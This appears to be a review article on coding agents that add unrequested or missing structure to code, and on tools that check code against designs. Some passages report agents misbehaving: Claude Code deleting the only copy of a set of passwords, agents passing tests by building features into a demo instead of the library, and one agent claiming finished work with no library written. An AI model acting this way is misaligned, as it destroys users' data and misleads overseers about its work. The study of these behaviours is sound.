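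The self-audit is more relevant to hallucinated structure because the model compares its code with the issue, not just with tests. Among blocks that the tests did not need, models dropped 40.5% of those that changed behaviour the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's fix. They could partly tell unrequested changes from useful ones, even without seeing that fix.

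Removing only the blocks that both methods rejected was about as safe as the self-audit, with 98.3% of patches still passing, but it caught just 27.1% of the unneeded code. All of these methods clean up a finished patch, whereas the checkers in a later section give agents feedback while they work.

### When the request has no end

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop refactoring when the code no longer needs work. Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Unlike a bug fix, which is finished when the bug is gone, it has no definite stopping point.

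Researchers gave 60 Java programs to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Fifty were short, clean implementations of standard algorithms, and ten were highly graded student projects with several classes. A language model playing a developer then asked for refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. Across five models, this produced 3,000 turns, and the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of them (15%).

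The first turn usually made the code less complex and reduced the number of problems a standard checking tool found. Later turns brought little further improvement, while the classes became more dependent on one another.

Jiang and colleagues counted the classes, interfaces, enumerations and methods that the agents added and removed. This is closer to a count of added structure than lines or blocks are. The averages for the algorithm programs, which started with between 13 and 229 lines, include:

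| Model | Elements added | Elements removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 16.4 |

The agents also split code up much more often than they put it back together. In the student projects, GPT-5.5 moved code into a new method or class an average of 22.6 times per project, and merged such code back into the place that used it an average of 0.1 times. In the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 removed elements it had added in earlier turns, an average of 13 per program.

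Agents sometimes changed code after first declining to. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to leave an algorithm program unchanged, after about three turns on average, but it also made the most changes after that point. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns where its messages seemed to say no change was needed. A keyword search identified those messages, so some may have been misclassified.

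The new methods may not count as hallucinated structure, because the user asked for refactoring, and splitting a long method into shorter ones is a normal way to do it. The additions have some basis in the specification, even if the code was better without them. They are good evidence that agents build too much when someone keeps asking for refactoring, but weaker evidence that agents depart from their instructions.

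The simulated developer was also a deliberate worst case, since few people would ask ten times without giving a reason. The pattern still appeared in smaller experiments with more specific, expert-style requests and with large open-source projects. Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the programs still worked after the edits.

### Files that nobody requested

Agents can also exceed narrow instructions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, using models from 2025, on small tasks from 115 Python repositories. It measured how often an agent left behind a new file that the task had not called for, excluding temporary files that the agent deleted before finishing.

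| Task | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a function | 0% | 10.3% |
| Moving a function or deleting a file | 0% | 6.5% |
| Running or testing a function | 2.5% | 79% |

The 79% is for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The files in this group of tasks were typically test scripts and drafts, and someone who asks an agent to test a function may welcome a test file. The wording of the task made a large difference for smolagents with GPT-5, which left unrequested files in 1% of runs when told to execute a function and in 81% when told to test one. Agno had the lowest rate with two models, but that rate may be misleading because it failed to carry out nearly all of these tasks with either model.

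On the function-completion tasks, the study's "body change" measure compares only docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of Python functions. The agent is supposed to write the code below the docstring, so there is no original code to preserve. The measure reaches 59% on these tasks, but this doesn't mean that agents rewrote existing code in more than half of the runs. On the file tasks, the measure compares whole functions, and the highest rate is 38%.

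Neither measure counts hallucinated structure. A new file may contain only a few lines that call an existing function, and an agent can add a class without creating a new file.

Do and colleagues also tried to reduce the unrequested files. They gave two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of rules, including one against creating files unless the task required it, but the average rate rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.6% in one agent and from 6.4% to 7.2% in the other. The rates fell to 0.3% and 2.2% when the researchers selected rules for each task and added specialised tools, such as one that could replace only the body of a named function.

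Clear instructions can still matter. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, in which an agent might do more than the user had authorised. In one scenario, Claude Code deleted the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish. In paired versions of the same scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases without that passage. The experiment counted actions such as deletions, so it does not show that a similar passage would stop an agent from writing extra classes.

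### Programs with too little structure

Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) found the opposite problem in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* They compared programs that students and language models wrote for the same assignment, a Java version of the board game Kalah. Each player has six small pits, called houses, and a larger one, called a store, and the players move seeds around the board.

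The students were postgraduates who took the same course in 2021, before AI coding assistants were widely available, or in 2024, when some may have used one. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the game 90 times per prompt, using three prompts that gave different amounts of design advice. The researchers kept only programs that passed all 19 of the assignment's tests.

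They identified six concepts in the requirements that could each be a class: Board, Game, Player, Pit, House and Store. Even with the most detailed advice, the models represented fewer of them than the students did:

| | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of concepts with a class | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Programs with a class for the board | 82% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
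| Programs with a class for houses | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |

The models' programs were generally smaller and simpler, but they put more of the work in a single class. Zhang and colleagues regard this as oversimplification, because a class that handles several concepts is harder to understand and change.

A missing House class may not be an omission in the sense used here, because the requirements describe houses but do not say that the program must have a class for them. A small game can record the seeds in a list of numbers. The researchers' choice of six concepts is a judgement about good design, like the experts' implicit classes in the comparison of class diagrams. However, the most detailed prompt told the models to build their classes around the concepts in the requirements, so a model that received this prompt and left out the House class did not follow it closely.

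These results also don't show that the models avoided unsupported classes, because a program can lack classes that a designer would expect and still contain classes that nobody requested. GPT-5.4's programs had a median of six classes but represented a median of three concepts. Some of the other classes probably handled jobs such as input and output, but the study did not check whether the requirements called for them.

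### What decides between too much and too little?

In the refactoring experiment, GPT-5.4 added an average of about 48 elements to short algorithm programs, but in the Kalah comparison, none of the 90 games it wrote had a class for houses. Whether a model overbuilds or underbuilds therefore can't depend only on the model.

The requests differed in what counted as success. A Kalah program had to pass its tests, which a program with very few classes can do. Without design advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median program had one class. In the refactoring experiment, the user kept asking for structural changes and never said that the code was good enough, so adding another method was always a plausible response. Issues in existing repositories come with a definite problem to fix and a structure to fit into. On those issues, the agents left about as much unneeded code as developers did.

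The effect of design advice fits this explanation. Adding one sentence that asked for a clear object-oriented design suited to the requirements raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's median from one class to two, and detailed advice raised it to four. But the experiments also differed in their programs, agent software and number of requests, so they can't establish that the wording of the request was the cause.

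Programs with more structure did not always have the structure the designers wanted. GPT-5.4's median rose from four classes per program with no design advice to six with the detailed advice, but none of those six-class programs had a House class.

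## How can added structure be detected?

A tool can detect added structure only by comparing the program with something that lacks it, such as the design. Compilers and tests do not use the design, which is why the library program compiles and passes its tests. Other methods compare the code with the design or with rules that express parts of it. They can find Notifiable, but they also raise false alarms, and flaws in the design make their results less reliable.

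### Compilers and static analysis

A Java compiler rejects the invented call `dueDate.isPast()` because it checks that each method called exists in the class that should provide it. Python doesn't check this in advance, so a call to a missing method fails only when the program reaches that line. Static analysis tools can find many of these calls earlier.

In April 2026, Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many hallucinations automated checks can detect in generated code. Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote Python code for three benchmarks that require libraries, and 8.1% to 40% of their answers used library features that don't exist. The researchers checked the code with mypy and Pyright, which look for mismatched types and missing names, and with a grammar they built from the libraries' documentation. The tools detected 14% to 85% of the hallucinations, depending on the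 model and the benchmark.

Some of those detections were lucky. The researchers examined 200 hallucinations from each benchmark and checked whether each alarm from mypy or Pyright concerned the actual mistake. They also estimated how many of the hallucinations static analysis could ever catch:

| Benchmark | Any alarm | Alarm for the right reason | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
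| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Better tracking of how data changes type inside a program would close part of the gap between the last two columns. Errors beyond the ceiling depend on information missing from the code, such as the values in an input file or a format that the prompt left unclear. The rates come from Python code written mostly by older models, so current models may produce fewer such errors.

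A search for missing names cannot find LibraryItem or Notifiable, because both exist in the library program. A search for unused code would not isolate the additions either. Nothing in the program calls renew or isOverdue, but the design requires isOverdue.

### Tests

Tests can pass when a program has extra classes. They can also pass when the requested structure is missing, as *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found with two coding agents.

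The agents, GitHub Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces, as a library of reusable components for another framework, Angular. The researchers' 222 tests operated the table in a web browser. A browser can display a component library only as part of an application, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library.

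In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked but not read the test code. Eleven of these runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the tested behaviour was in the library or the demo for four parts of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid. In seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, the demo implemented at least one of these parts itself instead of using the library. Across the twelve runs, 12 of the 48 parts were in the library but unused, and 8 were missing from it. One agent reported that its implementation was finished, but it had written a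 single 1,758-line file and no library.

To confirm this, the researchers emptied the library's methods and reran the tests, a targeted version of the block-removal procedure in the previous section. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo's own copy handled the resizing. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The extra code is the second copy in the demo. The unused libraries are not hallucinated structure, since the task asked for them, and the parts missing from the library are omissions. But a near-perfect score could not distinguish these programs from ones with the right structure. An audit of the structure exposed the problem after 222 tests of behaviour had missed it. The study covers one task and two agents, with three runs of each combination, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

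### Comparing the code with the design

The most direct method has four steps:

1. Extract the classes, interfaces, relationships and methods from the code.
2. Set aside elaboration, such as constructors and customary getters.
3. Match the remaining elements with those in the design.
4. List what is left over on each side.

If D is the set of elements in the design and G is the set in the generated code, the additions are G \ D (everything in G but not in D) and the omissions are D \ G. Precision and recall summarise the two lists:

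precision = |D ∩ G| / |G|

recall = |D ∩ G| / |D|

The library program gives these counts:

| | In the design | In the code | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes and interfaces | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Relationships | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Methods | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The three methods are isOverdue, renew and notify. Member's notify method only implements the one in the interface, so the table counts them once.

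Recall is 6/6, or 100%, because nothing in the design is missing from the program. Precision is 6/13, or 46%, so more than half of the structure in the program has no basis in the design. F1, which combines the two, is 0.63. Measuring only recall would give a perfect score, as would the points scheme for the GPT-4-Vision programs.

F1 also has a weakness, because it treats additions and omissions alike. A program that implemented half of the design and added nothing would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, slightly higher than the library program's. Detecting hallucinated structure requires the precision and preferably a list of the additions.

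The second step requires the most judgement. Counting the three getters would lower precision from 46% to 38%, even though they aren't errors. An automatic tool can skip constructors and recognise getters by their form, but it cannot easily determine whether a new class helps to implement something in the specification. Its output is therefore a list of candidates for a person to review.

Extraction is easier, because a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of code, can reliably list the classes and methods in a Java file. A language model can introduce errors at this step. Siala and Lano, in *Using LLMs to extract UML class diagrams from Java and Python programs*, gave 30 short programs to five small open models and compared their diagrams with the output of rule-based parsers. For Java, roughly four in ten elements in the diagrams from two of the models, LLaMA and CodeLlama, were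 wrong (a precision of around 0.6). A checker built on such a model would report structure that is in neither the design nor the code. Larger models would probably do better, but a parser avoids the risk.

Parsers have trouble identifying the kind of relationship between classes, though. Siala and Lano compared the diagrams by hand, partly because the models' output formats varied and partly because a program cannot easily distinguish association, aggregation and composition. A strict comparison with Java code can therefore report a difference that the code cannot express.

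### Matching names and relationships

In the third step, small changes in the matching rule can alter the result considerably. In *NOMAD*, Giannouris and Ananiadou (2025) describe a system in which several language-model agents divide up the work of drawing a class diagram from requirements. To evaluate it, they wrote a program that compares PlantUML diagrams with a reference. The program ignores differences such as capitalization and plurals, but otherwise requires class names to be identical.

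The program matches relationships under two rules. Strict matching requires the same two classes, direction and type of relationship, while loose matching requires only that the two classes be connected. On a diagram of Northwind, a sample business database with 21 classes, GPT-4o working alone had an F1 for relationships of 0.52 under strict matching and 0.88 under loose matching. It had connected most of the right classes, but 22 connections had the wrong type or direction.

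Under strict matching, each of those 22 counts as both an addition and an omission, which can seem harsh when the only difference is a reversed arrow. Strict matching is still the better test for hallucinated structure, except for distinctions that the programming language cannot express. Loose matching can hide serious changes. If a model replaced the association between Loan and Book with `class Loan extends Book`, loose matching would still accept the relationship because the two classes are connected, even though every loan would now be a kind of book.

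Requiring exact names also causes another kind of false alarm. Suppose a model implements the library design perfectly but calls the Loan class Borrowing. The class no longer matches, and neither do its two relationships or its isOverdue method, because they belong to a class with the wrong name. Only Member and Book match, so precision and recall both fall to 2/6, or 33%, which is lower than the 46% precision of the program with seven additions.

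A person would see at once that Borrowing and Loan mean the same thing. A tool needs a list of corresponding names or a measure of similarity, but using similarity brings back the opposite error, in which LibraryItem is counted as a match because it resembles Book. It is safer to have someone confirm each proposed pair before the tool computes a score.

Some differences are in structure rather than names. In the requirements for one of Giannouris and Ananiadou's exercises, robots can be "of type" something. The reference diagram had a subclass for each type, whereas NOMAD used an attribute with a fixed list of values. Both are reasonable readings of the text, but the scoring penalised NOMAD's version. This problem should be less common when the model starts from a finished class diagram, because the designer has already chosen between subclasses and a list.

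### Reflexion models

Programmers were comparing designs with code long before language models wrote code. *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) introduced a method for systems too large to compare class by class. An engineer draws the main parts of the system and the connections expected between them, and writes a mapping that assigns pieces of code to those parts. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code, such as which function calls which.

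If H is the set of connections in the drawing and S is the set in the code, expressed in terms of the same parts, every connection falls into one of three groups:

- Agreement (the paper's term is "convergence"): H ∩ S, connections in both
- Divergence: S \ H, connections in the code but not in the drawing
- Absence: H \ S, connections in the drawing but not in the code

Divergences correspond to additions, and absences correspond to omissions. In the library program, mapping each class to the box of the same name would classify the connections from Member to Loan and from Loan to Book as agreements. The `books` list would be a divergence because it connects Member directly to Book.

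In the paper's main example, a developer used the method to study how NetBSD, a version of Unix with 250,000 lines of code, manages memory. The code contained more than 15,000 calls between functions. A seven-line mapping was enough, because one line could cover many files. For instance, one line assigned every file with "pager" in its name to a part called Pager.

The divergences included calls from the file system to Pager, which the developer had not expected. He inspected them and concluded that they belonged to optimisations in the file system. The calls were missing from his drawing but were not mistakes. A divergence identifies code that someone should inspect, but it doesn't explain why the code differs from the design.

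To find hallucinated classes, a checker based on this method should also list every class that the mapping leaves out. The paper's definitions exclude unmapped code from the comparison, which was useful for NetBSD because the developer wanted to ignore unrelated parts of the system. But nobody writes a mapping for a class they do not expect, so the comparison would miss LibraryItem and its connection to Book.

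Writing the mapping can be a lot of work. When an engineer at Microsoft applied the method to Excel, which had over a million lines of code, his mapping grew to almost 1,000 entries. Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?*, trained small neural networks to extend a mapping from a few files that a person had labelled. On ten open-source systems, the best network assigned an average of about 92% of files to the right part. Any connection to or from a misplaced file can produce a false divergence or hide a real one. The mapping is usually much easier for a program generated from a class diagram, because most classes have the same name in both.

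Later tools combine these ideas with UML. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes one called ReflexML, which attaches the mapping to the UML model itself and then runs a set of ready-made consistency checks.

### Architecture rules that run as tests

A team can also write parts of its design as rules and check them automatically after every change. Many such rules concern imports, the lines in which one file names the other files or libraries it uses. A typical rule forbids user interface code from importing database code. A program reads the imports, builds a graph of which module depends on which, and reports a failure if it finds a forbidden dependency.

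For the library, the rule "Member must not refer directly to Book" would catch the `books` list. It would not catch LibraryItem or renew, because a prohibition covers only what someone anticipated. A rule that lists what is allowed, such as "This package contains only Member, Loan and Book", works better against inventions. It would catch both LibraryItem and Notifiable even if nobody had foreseen them. It would also reject a useful helper class, so the team would have to update the list whenever the design grew.

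Many projects already state such rules in prose, in instruction files with names like AGENTS.md that coding agents read before they start work. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns these files into programs. A language model rewrites each instruction as a self-contained rule, and a coding agent then writes a check for it. Some checks intercept forbidden commands, others search the code for forbidden patterns, and architecture checks examine the graph of imports or the location of files. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction file of the code editor Visual Studio Code lists the subfolders of the editor's main folder, and the generated check rejects files placed anywhere else in that folder.

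Sharma tested ContextCov on 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a language model had compiled from each project's existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, of which 158 were architecture rules that a program could decide. The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human annotators examined a sample of 384 and found that 82.8% were real. The sample included only reported violations, so it does not show how many the checks missed.

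An agent using GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 tasks under three conditions. The share of its finished patches that violated no rule was 67.0% when it had only the instruction file to read, 50.3% when another language model criticised its patches, and 88.3% when ContextCov's checks reported violations to it. The comparison is biased towards ContextCov because the same checks supplied the feedback and the final score. All the remaining violations concerned code patterns rather than architecture. The checks did not reduce the share of tasks the agent solved, which was 57.3% with them and 53.0% without feedback.

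These results cover only written rules. A patch could follow all of them and still contain an interface the task did not call for.

### Language models as judges

Some rules depend on intent. For example, the Visual Studio Code file forbids one component from using another's stored settings to change that component, and a graph of imports does not show which component owns a setting. ContextCov has a language model check the code against such rules. Because the model's verdict may be wrong, it produces a warning instead of blocking the change.

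Unlike the other tools, a judge of this kind could in principle decide whether an added class helps to implement the design. The available evidence concerns easier questions. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, used four small open models to check whether code followed 980 written design decisions from 109 projects. One model judged each decision, and the other three reviewed its reasoning. In a sample that experts checked, the best models were more than 90% accurate. They did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, and worse when it depended on how the software was deployed or on knowledge within the organisation.

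For each decision, the judges received only the five pieces of code that seemed most relevant to a search step. The first model had instructions to answer "Not Compliant" if this code either contradicted the decision or showed no trace of it. A decision that the team had implemented only in other code could therefore count as a violation. Additions would be even harder to find this way, because the search starts from the text of a decision, and an invented class may be unrelated to any decision.

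Nguyen, Koe and colleagues (2026), in *Class Model Generation from Requirements using Large Language Models*, compared language models with human experts as judges of class diagrams. GPT-5 drew a diagram for each of eight sets of requirements. Two language models (Grok and Mistral) and two human experts scored each diagram from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as completeness and correctness. The researchers combined the scores into a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for each criterion. Agreement between the models and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

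That figure depends on very few bad diagrams. The published scores give 40 pairs of verdicts, and in 35 of them the models and the experts both found the diagram acceptable. Both found it unacceptable in three, all for the same pacemaker diagram, and they disagreed on the other two. The models gave slightly higher scores than the experts for completeness, correctness and adherence to standards. Both consistently noticed major structural errors but penalised subtle ones less, and one unsupported relationship in a large diagram is a subtle error.

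None of the five criteria counted extra elements. The completeness scale, for example, measured the share of important requirements that the diagram covered, so a judge could correctly give full marks on it to a diagram with several invented classes.

*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026), a larger study, used both a language model and people to evaluate architecture diagrams that models had drawn from the code of 340 projects. The language model rated clarity, completeness and consistency, and was told to penalise both missing and extraneous elements when rating completeness. People assessed accuracy and level of detail, because earlier work had found automated ratings inadequate for these. The models' diagrams often showed individual pieces of code where the human versions showed larger parts of the system. If such a diagram were compared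 with a design, each of these pieces could look like an addition.

An experiment described in the next section found only weak agreement between a judge and a rule checker. A judge is most useful after a direct comparison has narrowed the question to whether a particular class, such as LibraryItem, has any basis in the specification. A person can then check the passage that the judge cites.

### When the design is out of date

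All these comparisons treat the design as correct, but in an existing project it may not be. Suppose the library's developers added renewals last year and never updated the diagram. A comparison would report `renew` as an addition, even though the team wants it. A model that rebuilt the program from the old diagram and left out renewals would get a perfect score.

Outdated diagrams are probably common. Sathvika and colleagues cite an analysis of about 15,000 architecture diagrams from open-source projects, 75% of which had not changed since they were created. Some of these may still be accurate because the project's structure hasn't changed either.

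Better evidence comes from *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, November 2026), which tested claims in the instruction files that coding agents read. The study covered 41,090 claims about where folders and files are in 3,346 open-source projects. Its checker could not find about 5% of the paths, but after reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that only 2.2% of the claims were real errors. The other missing paths were mostly things like example paths, which the checker had mistaken for claims about the project.

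Rules about which parts of the code may import which others were much less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One file banned a user-interface library because "we are actively removing it", while 132 imports still used it. The rule described the structure the team wanted while the code still had the old one, and most files did not mention this kind of difference.

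This makes the specification contradictory for a coding agent, because the file forbids the library while dozens of examples in the existing code suggest that using it is normal. A rule checker will report a violation if the agent follows the examples, but following the rule will make its code look different from the surrounding code.

The study also shows that an import checker can report false violations and miss real ones, even when a person has reviewed its rules. A language model translated the sentences into formal rules, and the first author reviewed every translation. The checker initially reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but human review rejected 18 of those reports, mostly because the formal rule did not match what its author meant. In a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold, the checker had missed a violation in five.

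In an existing project, it therefore helps to compare the code with the design twice, before and after a change:

new divergences = divergences after the change \ divergences before it

This removes old disagreements from the list, whether the code or the design is at fault. Ghimire and Damian did something similar for 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched code covered by a rule, and confirmed 14 that added a forbidden import. Five of the 14 were among the 1,728 commits with signs of a coding agent's involvement (0.29%), and nine were among the others (0.16%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

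The double comparison does not show whether a new divergence is an error. If the team requests renewals but nobody updates the diagram, `renew` will still appear on the list. The request is also part of the specification, so whoever reviews the list has to read both the request and the diagram.

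## What keeps generated code closer to the design?

Developers can write a fuller specification, present it in a different format, set the program's structure before the model starts, or send the model a checker's findings while it works. Setting the structure in advance makes most additions to the design impossible, and a checker can catch the kinds of addition its rules cover. Fuller specifications and better formats have mainly made programs more correct or more complete. Nearly all the experiments counted how many tests the code passed or how many rules it followed, not how many additions it contained.

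### Saying more in the specification

In an experiment, Onagh and Nayebi linked explicit specifications to fewer unsupported assumptions. They gave each of 72 participants one of two Python tasks. One program had to suggest free times for a meeting, and the other had to decide whether a set of requests could share limited resources. Both descriptions left some rules unspecified. The meeting task, for example, mentioned "typical working hours" without saying what they were.

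A third of the participants went straight to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest had a longer template that also asked for invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on every program:

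| | No specification | Light structure | Explicit obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed tests | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Failure rate on tests for invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Participants' overestimate of their results, in percentage points | 22.8 | 5.7 | −22.2 |

Light structure reduced failures by 8.7% and explicit obligations by 47.2%, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test. Some tests checked rules that the researchers considered plausible but the task descriptions did not state, so a program could fail by making a different reasonable choice.

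The three groups differed significantly in a direct comparison (p < 0.001). A model that adjusted for the task also estimated that the explicit group had about half the level of failures of the group without a specification, but this estimate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Participants with the longer template also had to think harder about the problem before starting, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that thinking from the effect of the text itself.

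Programs whose specifications listed forbidden behaviour were 35 percentage points less likely to fail because of an unsupported assumption. Only the longer template asked for such a list, so this does not show that the list itself was responsible. Acceptance criteria were associated with lower success, which Onagh and Nayebi attribute to harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that, as printed, only the light template has a field for acceptance criteria.

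Participants left parts of their written specifications out of their prompts to the model. They mentioned 60% of the elements in their explicit specifications and 45% of those in their light ones.

The participants also predicted how well their programs would do. Those without a specification overestimated their results by about 23 points, both at first and after revising their programs for a new requirement. Those with explicit obligations underestimated theirs by 22 points at first and 18 points after revising. Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, although the two groups' initial errors were nearly the same size, in opposite directions. Still, someone who doubts a program is more likely to read it closely enough to find Notifiable.

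None of these figures counts classes or methods. In the library example, the sentence "Members cannot renew loans" would rule out `renew` but not `Notifiable`. Writing a general rule against unsupported elements takes less foresight. Rahmanian and colleagues got better diagrams with a set of prompt rules that included one of this kind, though their scores did not count additions separately.

### The same architecture in five formats

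*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) changed only the format of a specification, not its content. The program was a task-management service with 25 routes (addresses at which it accepts requests) and seven components. Its five services, such as those for users and comments, could not call each other and had to communicate through an event bus, a component that passes announcements to the services subscribed to them.

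Canedo described this architecture in five ways:

- ordinary prose
- diagrams in Mermaid, a text notation similar to PlantUML, with numbered rules and the reasons for each decision
- a formal description of the routes in the OpenAPI format, with diagrams and rules
- the C4 notation, which describes a system as parts within parts
- interfaces in TypeScript, the programming language of the finished program, with rules about imports

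Six models each built the service three times from each description, for a total of 90 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the programs from 1 to 10 without knowing which format the agent had received. The last column below is the gap between a model's best and worst formats:

| Model | Average with prose | Average with its best format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 (Mermaid) | 0.17 |
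| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 (TypeScript) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 (Mermaid) | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 (C4) | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 2.42 |

Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for the strongest models and matters a lot for weaker ones, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5 had a slightly larger gap than GPT-5-mini, so the claim about strong models depends mostly on Sonnet. With three runs per combination, chance could also produce gaps of this size, since Sonnet's three programs from the Mermaid version scored 7.25, 8.75 and 9.50. Canedo reports no significance tests and calls the finding exploratory.

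A simple count gives a stronger result for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implemented 33% of the routes from prose and 100% from TypeScript interfaces. The count shows a large reduction in omissions but does not measure additions, which TypeScript itself would not prevent. Its compiler rejects a class that lacks a method the interface requires, but accepts one that has extra methods. For example, a `Loan` class with both `isOverdue` and `renew` would satisfy an interface that lists only `isOverdue`.

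Both Claude models wrote their shortest programs from the TypeScript version. Sonnet's averaged 1,311 lines, compared with 1,686 from prose, and Haiku's averaged about 1,170, compared with about 1,330. This is only weak evidence that the interfaces reduced additions, because the models may have written the same parts more compactly.

Canedo also checked each result automatically for missing components, missing routes and forbidden imports. The judge's scores for following the rules correlated at only 0.21 with the automated scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most programs scored near 100% on the automated check, leaving little variation to correlate with, but some of the disagreements were real. In 11 of the 90 runs, the automated check found no violations but the judge gave 5 or less. In some of these, the judge had detected a service reaching another through an object passed to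 its constructor, which an import check cannot detect. The judge also missed violations, and once gave full marks to a program with a forbidden import.

In three further runs, Sonnet received the same features and routes but no architecture, meaning no components, rules or file layout. It implemented every route, but none of the three programs had an event bus, and the judge's average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. The lower score does not indicate unfaithfulness, because the judge was comparing the programs with an architecture that Sonnet had never received. Without a design, Sonnet wrote a flat program with shared storage rather than inventing an elaborate architecture. The models in the Kalah experiment similarly wrote games with too few classes.

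### The cost of more architectural rules

Longer specifications can also do harm. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same blogging service repeatedly under a growing list of structural rules. The description of the service's 19 operations and the 291 checks on its behaviour stayed the same throughout.

At the lowest level, the agents only had to use a particular web framework. The higher levels added some or all of three requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables). Combining these with eight frameworks gave 80 tasks.

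Of the ten main combinations of agent and model, eight passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level. Those eight lost an average of 30 percentage points by the time all the requirements applied. By comparing tasks that differed in just one requirement, Dente and colleagues estimated what each one cost:

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
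| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 |
| SQLAlchemy mapper (Python) | −1.5 |
| Sequelize mapper (JavaScript) | −0.6 |

Most of the loss came from the databases, which not only constrain the structure but also require the agent to write extra code, with queries that can go wrong. The layered architecture is closer to what a class diagram specifies, and it led to a loss of about nine points.

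The agents mostly built the structure they were told to build, but lost these points by making more mistakes inside it. A program that broke a structural rule scored zero, but without that penalty the average loss would still have been about 28 points. Of the failed runs by one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% failed for breaking a structural rule, while 71% produced a server that started and then behaved incorrectly.

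More detail in the task sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of the checks when the task specified the layers and PostgreSQL, and 48% when it also named the mapper. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the mapper made it clearer how the code should access the data. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

These results are compatible with Canedo's because Canedo's judge rewarded programs for having the architecture, while the behavioural checks measured whether they worked. Neither study counted unrequested classes. The architecture check in *Constraint decay* looked for at least three of the four layers and for imports in the wrong direction, so it would not catch an invented class whose imports pointed the right way.

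### Taking structure out of the model's hands

The system that combines EMF's templates with a language model, which He and colleagues call IECoreGen, does not depend on the model's restraint. It starts from a class diagram and written requirements, and works in four steps:

1. The model reads both and writes a specification for each method in the diagram, covering its purpose, algorithm, inputs, outputs and the conditions before and after it runs.
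2. EMF's templates generate the Java classes, with each specification as a comment above an empty method.
3. The model fills in the methods one class at a time. It sees a shortened version of the class and a list of the methods that related classes offer.
4. A compiler checks the program, and the model repairs any errors.

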